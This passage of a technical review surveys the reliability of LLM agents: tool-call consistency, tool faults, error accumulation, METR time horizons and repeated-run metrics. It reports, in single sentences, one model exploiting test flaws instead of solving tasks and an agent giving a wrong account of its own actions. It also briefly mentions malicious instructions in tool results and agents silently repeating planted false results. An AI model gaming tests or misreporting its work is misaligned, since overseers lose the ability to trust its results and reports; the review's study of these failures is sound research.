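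*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines providers' documents, from which customers can learn of some changes. For example, Google announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash would go to version 3.8 from 8 October 2026. Providers give dates for retirements and replacements like this one, but not for changes to how they serve an existing model. These notices appear only on web pages, not in the model's replies, so the shop's software would carry on with the new model unless someone had read the notice.

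## Instability in choosing, calling and reading tools

When an agent calls a tool, one changed token can alter an order, a payment or an email. Tools also add variation because they may run on other companies' servers, fail at unpredictable times and return data that changes from day to day.

### The steps of a call

To file the return of Davis's bottle, the model reads the tool descriptions, decides whether it needs a tool, chooses one and fills in the arguments. The application runs the call, and the model interprets the result.

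A model can misread a tool when its description is incomplete. If the return tool's description omits the need for item numbers, the model may enter "water bottle" instead. With a large catalogue, the model may not see the right description at all. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test from Apple, has 511 tools, too many for all their descriptions to fit into the prompt, so its agents first search the documentation for suitable tools.

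A model may also skip a tool it needs. In one test in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), an agent with a unit converter did every conversion from memory. The language model grading the run gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. The opposite mistake is to make a redundant call. *ParaRecover* (2026) found that this was the hardest error for its two models to identify, since it usually causes no visible failure.

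Choosing a tool is hardest when two tools have overlapping descriptions. For example, a shop's tools for returns and exchanges take similar arguments, and if the model picks the wrong one, a customer who wants a refund for a bottle gets another bottle instead. Even if the model picks the right tool, a wrong argument can send the refund to her gift card when she chose her credit card.

Finally, the model may accept a result that makes no sense. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted unrelated answers in web search results, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. The 14 models tested repeated such answers in 12.6% of cases on average.

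### Ten runs of the same task

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much an agent's tool calls vary when the request stays the same. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each performed 19 office tasks ten times, 1,140 runs in total. The tasks ranged from scheduling a meeting to vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The temperature was 1, the default at most providers. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the model or the system serving it.

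Tool Sequence Similarity (TSS) compares the order of tool names in two runs, $s$ and $s'$:

$$\mathrm{TSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EditDist}(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)}$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list of names into the other. Argument Consistency (AC) compares the arguments at each step that both runs reach. It divides the number of argument values the two calls share by the number of distinct values across both calls, then averages over the steps. With ten runs, both measures are averages over all 45 pairs of runs.

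Suppose Davis has asked for a refund to her credit card, and two runs go like this:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order (order number) | Look up order (same order number) |
| 2 | File return (order number, bottle, credit card) | File return (same order number, bottle, gift card) |

The tool names match, so TSS is 1. At step 1 the calls share their only argument and score 1. At step 2 they share two of four distinct values and score 0.5. AC is therefore 0.75.

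Now suppose run B uses the credit card but looks up Davis's customer profile before filing the return. Its list of tools has three names instead of two, and one deletion makes the lists match, so TSS is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. AC compares the return in run A with the profile lookup in run B, because both are at step 2, and gives that step 0, which makes the average 0.5. The harmless extra lookup scores lower on both measures than the refund to the wrong account.

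In the experiment, average TSS was 0.87 and average AC 0.69.

| Model | TSS | AC | Different tool sequences in ten runs (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

So the agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but gave them different arguments. Their final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Vague requests lowered TSS from 0.89 to 0.79 and AC from 0.72 to 0.52.

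Yagubyan then scored every run as correct or incorrect, and 77.1% were correct. When a model's TSS on a task was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when TSS was lower. AC had no significant correlation with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in the tools used is a warning sign of incorrect runs, while variation in the arguments is harmless.

### How far these conclusions hold

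TSS and correctness are linked partly because of how runs are scored. A run counts as correct only if it uses every required tool, so an agent that fails to send a required email in three runs out of ten loses points on both measures for the same omission.

The scoring is much more lenient about arguments. One task asks for a 30-minute "Design Review" with Bob on 2 March at 2 pm, but the published checks cover only the title, date and starting time, so a three-hour meeting without Bob would pass. Variation in an argument that the scoring ignores cannot lower the correctness score, so the study provides little evidence that such variation is harmless. Part of the gap between TSS and AC arises because an agent picks tool names from a list of ten but can word an email in countless ways, and AC treats every rewording as a difference.

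Yagubyan also reports that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps. But the runs were short, so this figure does not show that early steps are especially unstable. In 13 of the 19 tasks, the minimal solution needs only one or two different tools, and even tasks rated hard took three calls on average. If every run had three calls and first divergences were spread evenly over them, two thirds would fall in the first two steps. The study did not test the proposed monitor, which compares the first two tools in a live run with those in a reference run. In the example, it would flag the harmless profile lookup and miss the gift card.

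The paper also recommends clarifying vague tasks before switching models, on the grounds that vagueness had the larger effect on arguments. But it reports the two effects on different scales. When both are converted to the share of variance explained, the model and vagueness each account for roughly 8% of the variance in arguments. For tool sequences, the model accounts for 15% and vagueness for about 5%. Giving clear instructions is still good advice, but these numbers do not show that it matters more than the choice of model.

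Ma and colleagues provide direct evidence that the arguments in tool calls matter. They tested 12 models on 258 human-checked scenarios in which agents had to act on details in photos and screenshots. Every model failed more than half of the scenarios. In 53% of failures, the agent followed the right workflow but had extracted the wrong information from an image. Smaller models failed mostly at planning, while larger ones increasingly failed at reading details. If this pattern holds for other tasks, the sequence of tools called will be a weaker indicator of correctness as models improve, because good models will choose the right tools but fill in a wrong value.

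### Older models with poor documentation and wrong calls

In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 at temperature 0. On 212 tasks, they removed the descriptions of what the tools do, of their parameters, or both. In a second experiment, they cut off recorded runs partway, added a wrong tool call of the kind models hallucinate, and measured how often the agent could still complete the task.

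| Model | No descriptions | Wrong tool | Wrong parameter name | Wrong parameter value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.0 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 5.1 | 4.6 | 12.0 | 20.3 |

The figures show how many percentage points the task completion rate fell. Removing documentation lowered the rate modestly, probably because the names of tools and parameters already convey a good deal. For eight of the nine models, removing the parameter descriptions lowered the rate more than removing the function descriptions did. Some of these differences may be noise. One small model scored 1.5 points higher without the function descriptions, a difference of about three tasks.

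Wrong parameter values were especially hard to recover from for the open models, and larger size helped less than it did with wrong names. Qwen2.5-72B almost always recovered from a wrong tool but lost 13 points after a wrong value. Xiong and colleagues observed that agents tended to trust the response to a faulty call and carry on. A plausible reason is that a wrong parameter name often brings an error message, whereas a wrong but valid order number brings back someone else's order, with nothing to show that it is the wrong one. (The study's other experiments found that agents are also susceptible to malicious instructions in tool results.)

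These models are old, and the agents all used one simple method of alternating reasoning with actions, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems.

### Variation that comes from the tool

Even an agent that made identical calls every time could get different results. The same refund request might go through at dawn but exceed the shop's rate limit at noon. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) classifies the faults that agents encounter in production, including timeouts, dropped connections, rate limits, partial or empty responses, outdated data and changed schemas (the formal descriptions of a tool's fields and their types). Retrying can resolve a brief timeout or a temporary rate limit, but not a suspended account.

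Timeouts cause the most trouble when the call changes something. If the request to file Davis's return times out, the shop may or may not have filed it, and repeating the call is safe only if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Partial results can look complete, so if a customer has twelve orders and the tool returns only the first ten, the agent may tell her that the eleventh doesn't exist. Reordered fields can also cause errors, for example when a record holds two addresses and the agent uses whichever comes first.

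Live data can also differ between runs because the facts have changed. An order that was in transit this morning may have arrived by the afternoon, which changes the right answer to a return request. This isn't instability in the agent, but anyone comparing two runs has to know what the tools returned in each.

Iannillo and colleagues looked for common faults in 57,240 discussions of bugs and changes from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model classified the discussions, and two researchers checked a sample. Of the 13,824 failures they used, 71% were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing responses. In 91% of these failures, the fault persisted until someone fixed it. People are more likely to report a tool that always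 fails than one that times out twice a day, so these shares don't measure how often agents encounter each kind of failure.

#### Changed tool descriptions

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested how the small model Qwen3.5-9B handles changes that leave a tool's function the same. In 300 dialogues that each required one tool call, outdated examples or promotional wording in the tool descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and renaming or reordering parameters lowered it by 0.7. Adding one unnecessary tool with a similar description lowered it by 4.7 points, nearly as much as all the changes combined.

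The two smaller effects are too small to interpret. Four measurements of accuracy on the unchanged tools, all at temperature 0, ranged from 75.7% to 76.7%, and this spread is larger than the effect of changing the parameters. The effect of the extra tool is clearer, and it means that a shop can make its agent less reliable by adding a feature.

The researchers designed these changes themselves, then compared them with 11 entries from the change logs of the software companies Notion and Stripe. Six entries matched the description and parameter changes, three resembled the addition of similar tools, and two were larger restructurings that the experiment did not cover.

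In these tests, the model always saw the current tool description. An agent that reuses a call it stored last month faces a further risk, because the call is invalid if a parameter has since been renamed. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that outdated records accumulate and that few systems check them against the current version of the tool.

### Faults without an error message

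*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares how agents respond to reported and unreported tool faults, in 1,920 trials with six models. When a tool reported an error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool returned a wrong value in the correct format, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Instructing the agents to check the result after every call did not eliminate the difference between the two kinds of fault.

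Two runs without any fault agreed in only 63.3% of cases. Recovery from a fault has to be judged against this baseline, and only a missing tool clearly pushed recovery below it, to 39.9%. The agents' ordinary variation could hide the effects of milder faults.

Yang and colleagues tested how agents respond to plausible wrong results by changing the answers in web search results to ones that were outdated or easily confused with the truth. The 14 models adopted these answers in 68.0% of cases on average. A model should usually rely on search results over its own memory, so the questions it answered correctly without any tool are more informative. On those questions, the false result replaced the correct answer in 56.4% of cases. For example, without tools, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after a corrupted search, several named a monkey called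 Albert II.

How a result reaches a model can also affect whether the model accepts it. Six models adopted wrong numbers in 40.2% of cases when a code-running tool returned them, but in only 1.8% when the same output appeared in the user's message. The two conditions also differed in whether the models had tools available, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust in tools.

In the runs where two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases. But across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false result warned the user, so someone reading only those answers would rarely have known that a tool had failed.

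Whether an agent discovers a silent fault in time can vary from run to run. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline tool that reports a successful change to a booking without changing it. In one run, the agent reads the booking again before telling the customer that the change went through, while in another it does so only afterwards. The benchmark comprises 1,191 runs with injected faults in the simulated shop and airline of τ-bench. In 44 of these runs, the agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence came before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 runs, and too late in the other 27. The remedies differ because the agent ignored evidence it already had in the first group and should have checked earlier in the second.

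### Whether newer models cope better

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It disturbed the tools in several existing tests with failed calls, missing data, false or misleading output and irrelevant text, while keeping every task solvable. The following scores are averages of four runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

| Model | Normal tools | Disturbed tools | Share of score kept |
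|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.28 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.81 | 0.61 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 0.69 | 0.46 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.57 | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.56 | 64% |

Newer models generally kept a larger share of their score than older ones from the same company, but even the good ones lost about a quarter. A high score with normal tools doesn't guarantee robustness, since Qwen3-Max outscored GPT-5.2 there but fell behind it when the tools were disturbed. The disturbances were harsher than average because the researchers had optimised them to mislead a strong model. Failed calls did the most damage. This doesn't necessarily contradict the research on silent faults, because an agent can notice an error message and still lack the information it needs to finish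 the task.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes agents more robust. Wang and colleagues conclude that it does not, and suggest that reasoning models build elaborate explanations around false data. But in their own τ²-bench tests with disturbed tools, six of the eight models they tested with and without reasoning kept a larger share of their score with it, though some of the differences are small. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, reasoning versions of models noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions and changed their plans more often, but did not recover more often.

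Using a larger model seems to help little against tool faults. Iannillo and colleagues injected their mix of MCP faults into 25 tasks and ran them with two open models from OpenAI, one with 20 billion weights and one with 120 billion. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no larger share of its normal score, though the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a modest advantage for either model. Most of the injected faults were permanent, so even a perfect agent would probably have lost points. This may partly explain why the fall looks so severe compared with the results of Rabanser and colleagues, whose models mostly handled injected faults well.

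A model's age is a poor guide to how well it handles changed tool descriptions. GPT-4o-mini's score on 200 function calls fell by 2.5 points when Chattopadhyay and colleagues altered the interface. On the same test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small but much newer model, got 45 calls wrong that it had previously got right.

Recent commercial models still accept plausible false results. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6 on a subset of their search questions, and all four adopted the false answer about half the time. The models adopted it 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Progress has been clearer on disturbances in general than on this weakness, although no single test has tracked the same faults across several generations of models up to the current ones.

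The software between the model and the tool complicates all these comparisons. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times with added guidance, while OpenAI's framework turns the failure into a message for the model. The same model can therefore receive different text after the same tool failure. In the tests by Iannillo and colleagues, agents built with the LangChain framework kept more of their score than those built with two alternatives. But they also encountered fewer faults than agents built with one of the alternatives, which made many more calls, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of good error handling from that of encountering fewer faults.

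Luck can also distort results. *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that an agent that retries everything looks robust if the fault is gone by the next call. Retrying would not help with a permanent fault, where the agent should switch tools or hand over to a person. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) controls for this by giving each task a fixed plan of faults and replaying it identically for every agent.

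## How errors accumulate and are repaired over many steps

An agent usually needs several steps to finish a task, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. The simplest way to estimate the damage is to assume that every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and that a single failed step ruins the run. A run of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

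Suppose a return takes 20 steps because it covers several orders, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. The whole return succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For a 50-step run to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed with probability $0.9^{1/50}$, or about 99.8%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps that a model can complete with success rate $s$:

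$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | 20-step run | 50-step run | Longest run with at least 50% success | Longest run with at least 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 68 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.8% | 96% | 90% | 346 steps | 111 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 692 steps | 223 steps |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can hide progress. They note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to reach the opposite conclusion, that models of this kind are doomed. Both arguments depend on how well the assumptions hold.

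### Harmless errors and repairs

Some errors do no harm. An agent may open the wrong order, see another customer's name and open the right one. If half of all errors are harmless, the rate of damaging errors in the 20-step return falls from 5% to 2.5% per step, and the success rate rises from 36% to 60%.

Now suppose instead that every error matters, but the agent notices 80% of its failed steps and retries each of them once, with a 95% chance of success. A step then succeeds with probability

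$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988,$$

and all 20 steps succeed with probability 0.988²⁰, or 79%. Of the 1.2 failures that remain per 100 steps, 1.0 are errors that the agent never noticed and only 0.2 are failed retries. Unlimited retries would therefore raise the success rate only to 82%, whereas noticing every failure and retrying once would raise it to 95%.

Detection depends heavily on the type of fault. At the detection rates from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the 20-step return would succeed 88% of the time if every failed step produced an error message, but only 64% of the time if each one returned a wrong value in the correct format. The 64% figure is probably too high, because false alarms inflated the detection rate used to calculate it.

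Better error repair seems to be one reason models can now handle longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation nonprofit METR, attributes this improvement mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The repair calculation assumes that a failed step does not make later steps harder. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

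All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce the same result, although Qwen3-32B's accuracy started higher and declined.

The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, some correct and some wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this effect, in which a model is more likely to make new errors when its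 context contains its own earlier errors. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one.

If one error ruins a run, self-conditioning cannot lower the success rate, because the run has failed before the effect begins. It matters when errors can be repaired, because the agent usually retries with its failed attempt still in the context. In the 20-step return, if this lowered the success rate of retries from 95% to 50%, the success rate of the whole return would fall from 79% to 54%.

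Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete tasks rather than continue the pattern in the text. Another possible reason they give is that the software removes the models' earlier reasoning from the context. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers.

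Telling models to check their earlier work had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a model without reasoning, but this works only when the latest turns contain everything the model needs. It would harm a refund agent's performance, for example, if the deleted turns included the customer's choice of credit card.

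Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. In one case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may repeat a mistake because the same confusing page misleads it each time. Only an experiment that changes the history can distinguish this from self-conditioning. Xiong and colleagues planted tool errors, but they measured whether agents finished the task, not whether they made more errors afterwards.

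Later work suggests that models are particularly prone to losing track of their progress. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models had to write down a counter and read it back at every step. Inserting extra blocks of text into the context caused far more errors in the counter than in the processing of the current item. An agent might therefore handle each order correctly but lose count of how many it has done.

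Current models do worse on longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event triggers the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. Its score fell much less when the model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming tool, so the decline depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. Longer scenes may also be harder to design, so the result does not isolate the effect of earlier errors.

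### Unfinished runs

*ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) reports repeated runs of an agent system with built-in checks and retries. The system, also called ARIA, tests the touchscreen software in cars. One agent looks at a screenshot and chooses an action, a second finds the matching button, a third checks that choice, and a fourth compares the screen before and after the action. If the third agent rejects the button, the second has to choose again. A run ends with the verdict OK or BUG, or with ERROR if the agents use up their retries or reach the ten-step limit.

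The researchers ran six scenarios five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Scenario | Correct verdict | OK | BUG | ERROR | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status bar | OK | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Bluetooth switch | OK | 5 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| System settings | OK | 4 | 0 | 1 | 41 |
| Search for the seats app | OK | 4 | 0 | 1 | 42 |
| Wi-Fi access point switch | OK | 1 | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Language selection | BUG | 0 | 5 | 0 | 67 |

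Of the 30 runs, 24 reached the correct verdict, four stopped without a verdict, and two reported a bug that did not exist. The scenarios with the shortest navigation had the same outcome in every run, while the Wi-Fi scenario, which required the most interactions, produced all three outcomes. Azevedo and colleagues write that completed runs never contradicted each other, but their table shows one OK and two BUG verdicts for Wi-Fi.

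Six scenarios with five runs each are too few to establish how variation grows with length. A scenario with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all five runs 33% of the time, so the scenarios with four successes may not really differ from those with five. The number of calls is also an imperfect measure of length, because retries add calls and make runs that hit errors look longer.

Language selection needed almost as many calls as Wi-Fi but never varied. This may be partly because ARIA tends to report a bug when it gets lost, and language selection did have a bug. In a single pass over 30 scenarios, ARIA reported bugs in 10 of the 19 working features on which it reached a verdict.

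In the same pass, a single agent doing all four jobs always reached a verdict but reported 18 bugs that did not exist. The four-agent version, with its checks, reported 10 such bugs but left eight runs unfinished. An unfinished run is easier to spot than a false bug report, though someone still has to deal with it. The single agent also sometimes performed an action correctly and then, with the whole conversation in its context, gave a wrong account of what it had done and reported a fault in the car's software. After a stronger model repeated the doubtful runs, both versions reached the same overall accuracy.

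In a somewhat larger experiment with programming agents, completion was again the main source of variation. *AgentLens* (2026) ran each of 32 combinations of task and simulated user five times with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because its results were likely to vary. The model passed 15 combinations every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16. Whether the finished work passed formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score.

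### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

A step can be a single click or an hour of debugging, so counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can work unsupervised.

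tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes both of METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The reliable length is thus less than a fifth of the typical one. If failures occurred at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes.

The gap is wider because some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *cua-speedrun* (2026) found a similar split when it ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. The model succeeded every time on 42 tasks, four times on two tasks and never on the other six. If the overall success rate of 87% had applied equally to every task, the model would have succeeded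 all five times on only about 25 tasks and probably would not have failed any task all five times. Retrying is unlikely to help with tasks the model always fails.

#### The latest figures

The most recent horizons are long but uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% success horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to establish an upper limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from that chart as 4 hours. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours or more, its 80% horizon is again at most a quarter as long.

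*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, AI systems designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be 13 hours assuming a constant failure rate, or 7 hours using the ratio between the two horizons measured for GPT-5. These are rough estimates from a second-hand figure.

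For many businesses, even an 80% success rate is far too low. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If the 50% and 80% horizons both double every four months and keep the ratio they had for GPT-5, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about ten months after the 50% horizon.

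#### Beyond the test tasks

METR cautions that its tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from skilled people who were new to the task, and someone familiar with the project would often be faster. After METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, 31 of its 228 tasks were at least 8 hours long, but METR had timed people on only five of those. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon also depended heavily on how METR (2026) scored runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task.

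Agents do less well in companies' records of their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026, agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. If the failure rate were constant over the length of a task, doubling the length would square the success rate, and 46% would fall to about 21%. The smaller drop again suggests that length is only one source of difficulty. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

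Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after raising OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He estimates that projections from METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Experts who know the project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, which could explain much of the gap but not all.

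METR's tasks are also unusually forgiving. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them punish mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, see that it fails and fix it before submitting. A refund agent that pays the wrong account may be unable to reverse the payment, so the tasks it can complete reliably could be much shorter than an 80% horizon measured on software would suggest.

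## Measuring instability with repeated and perturbed runs

Suppose two refund agents each get 90% of their runs right. The erratic one has a 90% chance of success on every request, while the predictable one always handles the same 90% of requests correctly and always fails on the other 10%. Running each request once gives both agents a score of about 90%, so only repeated runs can tell them apart.

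### At least one success, or nothing but successes

pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all $k$ succeed. Both are averages over tasks. If a task succeeds with probability $p$ in each run, independently, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and its pass^k is $p^k$.

| Runs ($k$) | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k | Predictable agent, either measure |
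|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 43% | 90% |

Researchers use pass@k for code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k along with τ-bench because each customer gets only one conversation, and the shop needs every conversation to go right.

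To estimate the two measures, a tester runs each task $n$ times, counts $c$ successes and averages these expressions over the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten runs and $k = 8$, nine of the 45 possible groups leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 20%. An agent with a 90% success rate has a true pass^8 of 43%, and its estimates average 43% over many tests. Low estimates like the 20% are offset by the 35% of tests in which all ten runs succeed and the estimate is 100%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead would give 55% on average. The tester needs at least $k$ runs per task, so five runs are too few to estimate pass^8.

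*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original τ-bench result, in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on retail tasks but solved only 25% of the tasks in all eight of eight runs. (The paper mislabels the second figure, which is pass^8, as pass@8, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight runs.) If all the tasks had been equally hard for GPT-4o, its pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, or 2%. If it had always solved some tasks and never the others, its pass^8 would have been 61%. The 25% figure therefore suggests that GPT-4o nearly always solved a good number of the tasks, while its results on many others varied by chance from run to run.

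*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this family of tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-run success rate. The ratio is the probability that two more runs of a task would succeed if one already has. It is 0.81 for the erratic agent and 1 for the predictable one.

### Fifteen models under four conditions

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were the 165 questions of GAIA, which call for web searches, files and code, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. They ran each model on every task five times under normal conditions. They also tested each model with reworded instructions, changed tool interfaces and injected faults.

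Only the ordinary models ran at temperature zero, so comparing their consistency with that of the reasoning models partly compares greedy decoding with random sampling. Rabanser and colleagues warn that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the temperature that gives their best accuracy.

#### Agreement on the outcome

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task agree on success or failure. If a share $\hat p$ of the runs succeeds, the variance of the results is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is largest, at 1/4, when half of them succeed. The scores on the study's public dashboard, which Princeton University hosts, fit the formula

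$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - 4\hat p(1-\hat p) = (2\hat p - 1)^2,$$

averaged over tasks.

An earlier formula in Princeton's *Methodology* contained a mistake. It divided the sample variance, which has $K-1$ in its denominator for $K$ runs, by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ and subtracted the result from 1. Whenever the runs disagreed, the ratio was $K/(K-1)$, which is more than 1, so the score was negative and the software set it to zero. The researchers corrected the calculation after readers pointed out the problem.

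| Successes in five runs | Earlier score | Corrected score | Chance of this result if $p$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.25% |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 31.25% |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 62.5% |

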